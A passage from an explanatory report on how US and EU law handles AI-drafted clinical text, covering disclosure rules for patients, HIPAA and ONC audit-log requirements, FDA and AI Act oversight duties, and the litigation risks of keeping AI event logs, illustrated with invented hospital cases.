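These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption covers most of what the MyChart tool produces, so UC San Diego's disclosure is largely voluntary. The disclosure probably wouldn't meet the requirements, since it appears at the end of the message and doesn't mention AI.

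The legislature's reasoning resembles Gillette's argument that a message becomes the clinician's own once the clinician has checked it. However, the statute doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require any record of the review. In the simulation with 20 primary care physicians, 19 sent at least one reply that still contained an error. Those physicians were licensed and had the draft in front of them, so in California their patients would probably have received no disclaimer. If an unlicensed assistant reviewed the draft, the disclaimer would still be required, however careful the review.

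California hasn't changed this disclaimer rule since. AB 1979, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision support. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces a summary that describes the disclaimer duty as existing law.

### Texas and other states

Texas has no exemption for reviewed messages. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, to tell their patients. They must also review all records that AI creates. National Law Review points out that the law doesn't specify what the notice must contain or whether it should be spoken or written.

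A second law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. Its health care provision, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), covers AI used "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must give a plain-language notice no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice can be a link to a separate web page.

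| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | AI used for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | AI used in relation to care |
| Patient learns of it | In each message | At no set time | By the first day of the service |
| Clinician review removes the duty | Yes | No | No |

It isn't clear whether HB 149 covers Dr. Varga's drafting tool. The law requires a notice that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, and the man with pneumonia never interacted with the tool. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when patients interact with AI, but the law's phrase "in relation to" could cover much more. A cautious hospital would include drafting tools in its notice, since adding them takes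 almost no effort.

A hospital that violates HB 149 gets a warning and 60 days to fix the problem. After that, it could owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't. Only the state can enforce the law, so a patient who was never told about the AI can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under HB 149.

Other states have mostly regulated particular professions or uses. Utah requires people in regulated occupations, including health care, to disclose prominently that they are using AI. The American Medical Association lists Illinois, Nevada and Utah as states with laws on AI in mental or behavioural health. Maine went further in April 2026 with HB 2082, which requires licensed mental health professionals to obtain consent, not just give notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That same month, a Rhode Island House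 committee recommended a bill that would require providers to tell patients when AI documents their visits, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

### Matching the disclosure to what the clinician did

A general notice on the first day of care doesn't require a log, but it doesn't help patients identify the messages AI wrote. A disclosure on each message can do that only if the software records what happened to the draft.

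Suppose that three days after discharge, before anyone has noticed the missing allergy, the man with pneumonia asks the hospital whether he can safely take amoxicillin, a penicillin his dentist wants to prescribe. The tool finds no allergy on his list and drafts a reply saying amoxicillin should be fine. The table shows several ways Dr. Varga could respond, assuming that a statement like UC San Diego's appears whenever she starts with the draft and that she doesn't remove it.

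| What Dr. Varga does | What the patient reads about AI | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the draft and sends it unchanged | Part automatic, "reviewed and edited" | No, she edited nothing |
| Starts with the draft and corrects it | Part automatic, "reviewed and edited" | Yes |
| Starts with the draft, deletes it and writes her own reply | Part automatic, "reviewed and edited" | No, none of the AI's text is left |
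| Starts a blank reply and pastes in the draft's main sentence | Nothing | No, AI wrote that sentence |

In the first case, the patient gets dangerous advice along with an assurance that a physician has edited it.

UC San Diego's access log records which button the physician clicked. That is enough to add the default statement but not to tell the first three cases apart. To tell them apart, the software has to compare the unedited draft, which an AI event log would keep, with the reply just before it goes out. It could then leave out the statement if none of the draft remained, and leave out the word "edited" if the physician had changed nothing.

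Physicians sometimes discard AI drafts completely. *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication* (Tai-Seale, 2025) shows a draft that promised to reorder a patient's opioid painkiller, but the clinic sent the patient no reply. In another case, a woman asked for advice after her mother's suicide attempt. The model drafted general suggestions, but she received an entirely different message asking her to call a nurse, so an AI disclosure on that message would have been wrong.

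The hospital also has to decide how much AI text should trigger the statement. The reply about the elbow kept one friendly sentence from the AI draft and none of its medical advice, yet it carried the same disclosure as a reply written mostly by AI. The simplest rule is to disclose if any full sentence from the draft remains, and an unnecessary disclosure does a patient little harm. But if Dr. Varga reads the draft and repeats its mistake about amoxicillin in her own words, comparing the draft with her reply won't reveal the AI's influence.

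The software also cannot confirm that Dr. Varga read the draft properly. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading before they began a reply, which suggests that they were at least looking at the drafts. The median reading time was still only about half a minute for the patient's message and any draft together. As with labels for other clinicians, "sent by Dr. Varga" is therefore safer wording than "reviewed".

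### Can patients get a record of AI use?

AB 3030 and the two Texas disclosure laws don't give patients a right to a list of the AI tools used in their care. If a patient complains under HB 149, the attorney general can demand a general description of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring. This description wouldn't cover what the system did for that patient, and the law doesn't entitle the patient to see the description.

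Patients can ask for their medical records, and another act of the Texas Legislature (2025) requires health care organisations to post instructions for doing so. The records may show that AI was used if the hospital says so in the note, as Stanford does with its scribe. The AI event log is separate from the medical record, though, and no published guidance seems to settle whether the federal right to see one's records covers it. Until a regulator or court decides, patients can ask for the log, and the hospital will probably respond according to its own policy.

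A hospital with a MedLog-style log could fairly easily list the AI used in a patient's care, because the target field identifies the patient. It would need to condense the results, since a patient from Bern's intensive care unit would otherwise receive over a thousand entries from BEACON alone, most of them routine recalculations. One line for each tool would be enough, with the dates, the output, who received it and a link to any text that reached the record.

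For the man with pneumonia, one line might read, "Discharge summary, hospital course: AI draft from 11 notes, signed by Dr. Varga." He wouldn't know that a twelfth note existed, but he would know which paragraph to read skeptically. Because he remembers the hives, he might notice if that paragraph left them out.

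## What do laws and certification rules require?

A hospital can give a patient a list of the AI tools used in his care only if it has kept a record of them. No US federal law appears to require an AI event log or a banner above an AI draft. The European Union will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but not until August 2028 for AI medical devices.

Many of the relevant documents bind nobody, although software vendors sometimes call them all "requirements". A proposed rule has no force until the agency makes it final, and guidance only explains how an agency interprets the law. Certification rules bind developers who want the certificate. State laws on telling patients about the use of AI, such as those in California and Texas, are binding but don't require an AI event log.

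### Does HIPAA require a log of every AI output?

HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy of health information. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule's audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires these organizations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data.

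That one sentence is the whole standard, and it doesn't list any fields or mention AI. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule in 2003, it said each organisation could decide how to comply based on its own risk analysis.

A model's use of a chart is activity under this standard. The drafting tool fetched the pneumonia patient's data at 11:02:19, and a hospital with no record of that would struggle to show that it records activity in its systems. A row with the drafting service, the patient, the action and the time would probably be enough, since Dr. Varga's own rows in the access log contain no more than that. Nothing in the standard requires the hospital to keep the 312-word draft, the model version or a list of her edits, although people often claim that hospitals must log every AI output.

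Hospitals may pay less attention to the word "examine", but another part of the Security Rule, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires them to review audit logs and similar records regularly. A hospital that never looks at its access log could therefore be breaking the rule even if it stores every AI output. It may not need to store drafts to comply if it reviews the log every month.

HIPAA's six-year retention rule, 164.316(b), covers a hospital's written security policies and any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires it to document. The second common claim, that HIPAA requires hospitals to keep AI logs for six years, takes its number from this rule. The period runs from the date the hospital created the document or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. If a hospital adopts a policy on reviewing AI access in January 2026 and replaces it in March 2028, it must keep the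 old policy until March 2034.

The provision doesn't mention individual log entries. Some hospitals still keep their access logs for six years because the entries may help prove that a required review took place. This is a sensible precaution for access logs but a weak argument for keeping every AI draft, since the Security Rule never required anyone to document the drafts. If a draft becomes part of the medical record, state rules on keeping medical records may apply to it.

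HHS's proposed update to the Security Rule was still a proposal in February 2026. That month, the American Hospital Association asked the department to withdraw it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. Among other things, the association objected to a requirement that hospitals restore their systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack.

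### What HTI-1 made developers disclose

ONC's certification rules address AI more directly than HIPAA does. They bind developers, but they also affect hospitals, which need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that influences their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified EHR.

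ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023 and published it the following month. The rule's requirements for decision support replaced an older set on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). HTI-1 separates predictive tools from evidence-based ones. A predictive tool supports decisions with a model that has learned relationships from training or example data, and it produces an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that this definition applies regardless of the tool's risk. Evidence-based tools are mostly fixed rules, such as a reminder that a vaccination is due.

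A sepsis score is clearly predictive. Dr. Varga's drafting tool is harder to classify. It also learned from data, but its developer could say that it saves typing and doesn't support a decision. A family doctor who relies on the summary to choose an antibiotic might say that it does.

For each predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, HTI-1 required 31 "source attributes", which people usually call the model card. They fall into nine groups. The right-hand column shows what a developer might enter for an invented sepsis score:

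| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and developer | Risk of sepsis within 6 hours, from 0 to 100; developer's name and funding |
| Purpose | Adults on general wards; informs a clinician's decision |
| Out-of-scope use and known risks | Not tested in pregnancy |
| Development and inputs | Records from four hospitals; uses age but not race |
| Fairness | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it |
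| External validation | Tested by a university on two other hospitals' data |
| Performance | AUROC of 0.81 in that test |
| Maintenance | Developer checks performance every quarter |
| Updates | Full retest every year |

For another company's tool, the EHR only needed fields where the hospital could enter this information. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, and publish a summary of how they did so.

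None of this put a notice on Dr. Varga's screen. Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule that developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", who could be a few people in a hospital's IT department. The information also described the tool in general, so it couldn't have shown that a particular draft had missed a note.

A model card is also limited by what the developer knows. A card for BEACON would probably not have included a warning about old lactate results, because its developers had thought the effect was minor.

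### The feedback rule that leaves out AI

HTI-1 also contained a requirement similar to an event log, but for evidence-based interventions rather than clinical AI. Certified software must let users give feedback on these interventions and let the hospital export that feedback with the intervention's name, the action taken, the user, the date and the location.

Suppose the EHR reminds Dr. Varga to offer the pneumonia patient a vaccine, and she dismisses the reminder with the comment "already given". The hospital must be able to export a record of the reminder, her response and her comment. If she then corrects an AI-drafted hospital course, the certification rules don't require a similar record, because the feedback rule doesn't cover predictive tools.

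The rule also covers only what the software can do, so a hospital can have an EHR that exports this feedback without ever running the export.

### What HTI-5 proposed to remove, and what it removed

In December 2025, ONC proposed to cut much of this. Its proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the revised decision support criterion would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

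The proposal would also have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria. Three of them concern the access log, as the list in the Federal Register (2025) shows:

| Criterion | What certified software must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Auditable events and tamper-resistance, (d)(2) | Record specified actions, protect the log from changes and detect whether anyone has altered it |
| Audit reports, (d)(3) | Produce a report for a chosen period and sort the entries |
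| Auditing actions on health information, (d)(10) | Record actions on health information by default |

If ONC had removed these criteria, HIPAA would still have required hospitals to record activity, but hospitals could no longer have relied on a certificate as evidence that the software could do this. A large hospital could have tested the software itself, while one with two people in IT would mostly have had to rely on the vendor's claims.

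ONC justified the cuts by arguing that many functions were already so common that developers would keep them without a requirement, and that certification costs took money away from new products. For the model card, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to National Law Review, developers had told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with the information.

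Clinicians probably do make little use of the model card, since a busy physician has little reason to open a page about training data. The rule never required developers to show the card to every physician. The people most likely to need it are those who decide whether to buy a tool and what to monitor afterwards, and low use by clinicians is a poor measure of its value to that group.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association wanted ONC to keep both the decision support criterion and the security criteria. It warned that removing the security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that, without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI tools themselves.

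The final HTI-5 rule, which ONC published in October 2026, is much narrower than proposed. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Most of its changes to decision support take effect on 28 December 2026.

The final rule keeps the access log requirement because ONC retained all the privacy and security criteria. ONC has said it will consider its approach to these criteria in future rules. The rule drops the model card requirement by removing the source attributes for both predictive and evidence-based tools. It also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, but keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based ones.

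After December, a certified EHR must still be able to export a physician's response to a vaccine reminder, but its developer no longer has to disclose how a sepsis score performed in testing. This seems backwards, because a hospital can see what a fixed rule does by reading it but can't learn much about a trained model from the screen.

In a smaller change that affects AI labels, the rule removes two criteria on sending and receiving security tags in patient summaries. Those tags were meant to mark sensitive data, such as records that a clinic may not pass on, and had nothing to do with AI. But HL7's AI label, the AIAST code, is also a security label, so removing the criteria gives developers one less reason to build software that handles such labels well.

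Developers may choose to keep publishing model cards, since ONC points out that removing a criterion doesn't require anyone to remove the function. Some commenters feared that vendors would sell the missing functions back to hospitals as optional modules or premium features. ONC answered that customers probably pay for them already and would now be able to see the price. Legal 500 reports that ONC's analysis assumes developers will spend their savings on new technology rather than cut prices. A hospital could therefore pay the same for its EHR next year and get less information about the models in it.

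Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the information. For a drafting tool, the most useful terms would probably be advance notice of each new model version, a list of the data the tool receives, and the right to export inputs and unedited outputs. HTI-1 never required that export, so even before the change, a hospital that wanted an AI event log had to negotiate for it.

Hospitals may also need some of the lost information to comply with other laws. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The model card listed many of those inputs.

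ONC could bring some of the requirements back. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the agency may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It isn't clear that ONC wants new transparency requirements.

### When must clinicians be able to check the software's reasoning?

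The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. Congress has exempted some decision support from this. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software for clinicians isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
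3. It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The revision relaxed FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation. FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

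FDA considers automation bias under the fourth condition and is most concerned about it when a clinician must decide quickly. A physician with thirty seconds can't review the basis for an alarm, however well the screen explains it. An American version of BEACON would therefore probably count as a device.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how they tested it, and by describing in plain language how its algorithm works. Much of this can go in the labelling, which for software includes the manual. This information overlaps heavily with the model card that ONC has dropped, so developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to write one.

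FDA also recommends that the software show patient-specific information, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This is the most useful part of the guidance for anyone designing a notice. Dr. Varga's banner does not provide this kind of information, but a count of the missing notes would.

But Dr. Varga's vendor may not need to follow this advice. A hospital course describes what happened and usually doesn't recommend anything, so the vendor could argue that its tool isn't a device for other reasons. The guidance is also non-binding, and a developer can meet the four conditions another way. The developer usually makes the first judgement about whether its software is exempt, and FDA may never review it.

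None of this requires a hospital to log each output, but hospitals do have a narrower reporting duty when software is a medical device. If the device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer and keep its files on these events for two years. An AI event log would make these reports far more informative because staff could include the model version and the input, but FDA's rules rely only on someone at the hospital noticing the problem.

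### The EU's rules on logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the drafting tool in Groningen, Epic would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, since it usually falls in class IIa or higher. A drafting tool is high-risk only if it counts as such a device, which depends on what its maker says it is for. If the maker describes it as a writing aid, the articles on logging and oversight may not apply.

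Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring after sale. The Act doesn't list the fields that a medical log needs. Its only detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely by faces or other biometric traits, and it includes the time of each use and the people who verified the result. A provider could probably comply with far less than MedLog's nine fields, but Article 13 requires it to explain in the instructions how the hospital can collect, store and interpret the logs.

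Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. If a tool runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold all the logs, in which case the hospital's duty to keep them requires very little. The hospital would need a contract that gives it access.

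Six months of logs is short for investigating a fault that takes a long time to notice. Suppose a model starts to miss drug reactions on 1 January and the hospital finds out on 1 September. If the hospital has kept only six months of logs, the oldest entry is from 1 March, and staff can't use the log to find the patients from January and February. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" would support a longer period for a tool whose mistakes, such as a missing allergy, can stay hidden for years.

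Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

The weak point of Article 14 is the word "aware". A provider could argue that a banner and a training video make physicians aware, and the Act doesn't require proof that over-reliance has fallen. But in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians who had AI training. If regulators wanted Article 14 to change behaviour, they could ask providers for the results of a seeded-error test.

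Article 26 has the most practical consequences for hospitals. It requires them to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A safety officer who can't pause a failing tool herself arguably lacks that authority. A hospital that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

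Under the same article, hospitals must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the pneumonia patient's hospital were in the EU and its drafting tool were high-risk, this duty could apply to the list of note types, and leaving night notes off that list would then be a legal problem as well as a clinical one.

Article 26 also requires some deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This requirement applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. It doesn't cover AI medical devices as a group, so most patients whose doctors use a diagnostic model would get no notice under it.

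### When the EU duties start

High-risk duties were originally due in 2026 and 2027. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them:

| System | Articles | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage | 12, 14, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment | 12, 14, 19 and 26, except the duty to inform people | 2 August 2028 |

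A triage tool that is also a medical device could belong in both rows, and its provider should plan for the earlier date. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore still be using a 2027 model in 2030 without these duties applying, although few developers leave a model unchanged for that long.

The duties for medical devices could change again before they begin. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 wouldn't apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. A hospital buying software now would be unwise to treat August 2028 as certain or to sign a ten-year contract that gives it no access to logs.

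Article 50 of the Act applies regardless of risk level. It requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, except for tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user entered. A tool that writes a hospital course from 11 notes does more than standard editing, so it may need something like HL7's AIAST label even if it isn't high-risk. The Act doesn't require AIAST specifically, and this marking duty doesn't require a notice on Dr. Varga's screen.

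### Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, protect patient data, monitor the quality of their tools, assess risk and bias, and train staff. It also recommends telling patients about AI where relevant, and reporting AI safety events confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

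Its advice on monitoring is broader than anything in HIPAA or the certification rules. Hospitals should check tools both before and after launch, with more effort for tools that affect patients more directly. They should also ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they looked for bias. Asking these questions matters more now that ONC is dropping the model card, though a vendor can refuse to answer.

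The guidance doesn't specify log fields, a retention period or the wording of a notice, and a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. If the Joint Commission turned these recommendations into accreditation standards, few hospitals could ignore them, because hospitals can use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare. So far it has planned practical guides and a voluntary certification.

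Hospitals can use the following table to decide what to build. "Certified developers" means companies that want ONC certification for their software.

| Rule | Who is bound | Log duty | Notice duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls, 164.312(b) | Hospitals, insurers and their data contractors | Record and examine system activity; no duty to keep AI output | None | Binding |
| HIPAA documentation, 164.316(b) | Same | Keep policies and required documentation for 6 years; log entries not mentioned | None | Binding |
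| ONC audit criteria | Certified developers | Software must record actions, produce reports and detect tampering | None | Binding; HTI-5 would have removed them, but ONC kept them |
| HTI-1 feedback rule | Certified developers | Software must export responses to evidence-based tools, not predictive ones | None | Binding; kept |
| HTI-1 model card | Certified developers | None | Describe predictive tools to a limited set of users | Ends 28 December 2026 |
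| FDA decision support exemption | Software developers | None for each output | Let clinicians review the basis for recommendations, if the software is to stay exempt | Statute binding; guidance not |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs; keep those they control for at least 6 months | None | AI medical devices: 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | None | Design for oversight and awareness of automation bias; no set wording | AI medical devices: 2 August 2028 |
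| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals and other deployers | Keep logs they control for at least 6 months | Inform people about decisions under Annex III uses only | AI medical devices: 2 August 2028 |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | Monitor tools and report safety events; no set format | Tell patients where relevant | Voluntary |

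## What legal and privacy risks do the logs create?

US law mostly leaves hospitals to decide how long they keep AI drafts and prompts. Suppose the man with pneumonia takes amoxicillin three years after his discharge, has a severe reaction and sues. His lawyer will ask for everything the hospital has on the discharge summary, and an AI event log could help or hurt the people who worked on the summary.

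### Keep everything, or keep less?

Without the AI event log, the main evidence is a summary Dr. Varga signed and an access log showing that she never opened the night note while preparing the summary, which makes her look careless. The AI event log would show that the software never gave the model that note. This wouldn't clear her, since she could have read the note herself, but it would explain why a fluent draft misled her. Noori and colleagues list "liability management" among the reasons for a hospital to adopt MedLog.

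The same entry would help the vendor, whose model performed as well as it could with the 11 notes it was given, but hurt the hospital, which was responsible for the list of note types. A hospital that deletes its logs to protect itself may therefore also delete evidence that would help defend its own physician.

The argument for keeping less comes mainly from lawyers. *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner's advice to hospital counsel, points out that one AI transcription can leave behind audio, a transcript, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each with its own privacy and disclosure risks. James Flynn, a lawyer at another American firm, Epstein Becker Green, warns that keeping too much creates legal risk in litigation and says that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the narrative in the clinical note.

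If an AI draft gives the wrong dose and the physician corrects it before signing, the patient is safe, but the log still contains the draft. Three years later, an opposing lawyer can compare it with the signed note and ask what else the physician nearly missed. A low confidence score in the log can also look like a warning that the hospital ignored, even if it never appeared on anyone's screen.

This is a good argument for keeping such material out of the chart but a weaker one for deleting it, because a hospital can't know in advance whether a draft will embarrass a physician or help defend her. Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, US courts generally require it to preserve relevant records, even if they are due for deletion under its own policy. It is therefore safest to choose a deletion schedule before anyone has complained.

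### The three-way split

Flynn's colleague Alaap Shah recommends sorting AI material into three categories. For Dr. Varga's summary, the result might be:

| Category | Dr. Varga's summary | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Content that a clinician has reviewed | Signed hospital course | Medical record |
| Drafts and advice | Unedited 312-word draft | Wherever the retention policy says, for as long as it says |
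| System logs and confidence scores | Model version, call times, list of 11 notes | Technical governance files |

Under Flynn's test, an AI output belongs in the medical record if it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. The test works well for signed text, but less well for advice that a clinician considered and rejected. If a radiologist studies an AI warning and decides it is wrong, the warning has arguably informed her decision. The next doctor might also want to know that there was a doubt.

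The split can also leave an investigator with only part of the record. If the hospital deletes drafts after 90 days but keeps system logs for six years, it will still know which notes the model received but not what the model wrote. Giving both the same deletion date would avoid this.

MedLog has a similar separation for engineering reasons. AI outputs that influence care stay in the EHR, and the log contains only pointers to them. Noori and colleagues write that this would keep the log out of the legal medical record and out of HIPAA's "designated record set", the records that patients have a right to see. But patients may still have a right to see the log, because HIPAA's definition of that set includes other records a hospital uses to make decisions about patients. A log of risk scores that doctors consult could qualify wherever the hospital stores it.

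### Outside the chart, but still in the lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand information from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, the information must be relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. The same test applies whether the hospital files the information under "medical record" or "technical governance".

Courts have already dealt with this argument over EHR metadata, the hidden information about who created or changed an entry and when. *Estate of Lasiw v. Pereira*, a 2023 New Jersey Appellate Division case, concerned a man who apparently died shortly after he left a hospital that used Epic. His widow wanted an expert to inspect the metadata for his record. The hospital objected that the inspection would be burdensome and could expose it to a cyberattack, and it wanted her lawyers to carry at least $5 million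 of insurance.

The court called the metadata "clearly discoverable". It held that the hospital had to prove that producing the metadata would be too burdensome or that a privilege protected it, and that the widow didn't have to prove she needed it. The expert could view the record on a screen while hospital staff controlled the mouse. The metadata was discoverable even though it doesn't appear in a printed chart, so a hospital would struggle to argue that its AI event log is off limits just because it sits in another database.

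The hospital had also argued that Epic's software had changed since the patient's stay, so an inspection wouldn't show what staff saw at the time. Such changes are a problem for on-screen notices, but a hospital that logs the wording of each banner can at least prove what Dr. Varga's screen displayed.

New York requires more of patients, who must show "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail contains relevant information they can't get elsewhere. In *Banker v Scherl* (New York Supreme Court, 2025), a male patient pointed to gaps in his records, inconsistent dates and a scan report that described a woman. The court ordered the defendants to produce the audit trails and metadata. The man with pneumonia could probably meet this test too, since his summary reports a change of antibiotics but omits the reason given in the night note.

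Hospitals can't easily avoid producing an audit trail by claiming that the work would take too long. In an earlier New York case, *Vargas v. Lee*, an appeals court rejected a hospital executive's unsupported statement that compiling the trail would be "time-consuming", according to the Journal of AHIMA, a health-records magazine. Illinois courts give hospitals more protection. The New Jersey opinion says they presume that metadata isn't discoverable unless the person requesting it can justify an exception.

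During discovery, a court can order a company to hand over internal records about how it manages AI. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), patients allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage that its policies promised. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about the program's design and use, produce its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and name the board's members. The program's source code, data and rules stayed private.

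UnitedHealth had objected that the board's documents were irrelevant and had not claimed privilege, so a hospital could still try that argument. Many states protect some peer-review and safety records. But a hospital that wants to use its records to prove that it supervised a tool well can hardly keep them all secret. Shah describes the separate repository as "showing that you managed the risk responsibly", so someone outside the hospital may have to read it.

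The vendor may hold the log instead of the hospital. Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* describes this as a common problem. Foley & Lardner wants hospitals to settle who controls AI output in their business associate agreements, the contracts that HIPAA requires with companies that handle patient data. If the hospital's policy is to keep drafts for a year but the vendor deletes them after 30 days, the actual retention period is 30 days.

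### A radiologist rejects a correct warning

The legal risk is easiest to see when a doctor rejects an AI finding that was right. In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden weakness in one arm. Her doctors want to give her a clot-dissolving drug, but they need a brain scan first because the drug can be disastrous if her brain is bleeding. The AI flags a possible bleed. Dr. Okafor, the radiologist, looks at the marked area, takes it for a harmless calcium deposit and reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug, the bleeding worsens, and she has permanent brain damage.

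The log gives both sides something to use:

| Log entry | For the patient | For Dr. Okafor |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag displayed at 14:06:10 | She had a specific warning | The tool also flags normal scans |
| Flag dismissed at 14:06:52 | She took only 42 seconds | She opened the full images before deciding |
| Reason entered: "calcification" | The reason was wrong | She considered the flag and had a medical reason |
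| Past year: 120 flags on her scans, 60 of them false | Half were real bleeds | Half were false alarms |
| Past year: she rejected 63 flags, 60 of them correctly | She missed three bleeds | About 95% of her rejections were right |

The last two rows depend on someone having checked which flags were false. If the hospital has kept only the flag and the dismissal, the patient's lawyer can still tell a damaging story, and Dr. Okafor lacks most of the evidence she would need to rebut it.

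Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a disagreement between the radiologist and the AI would matter a great deal. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In some versions the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had flagged it.

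AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the flagged brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. AZmed sells AI for radiology, so it has an interest in showing that transparency prevents lawsuits. The participants also read short descriptions and did not hear from opposing experts, as jurors would in a real trial.

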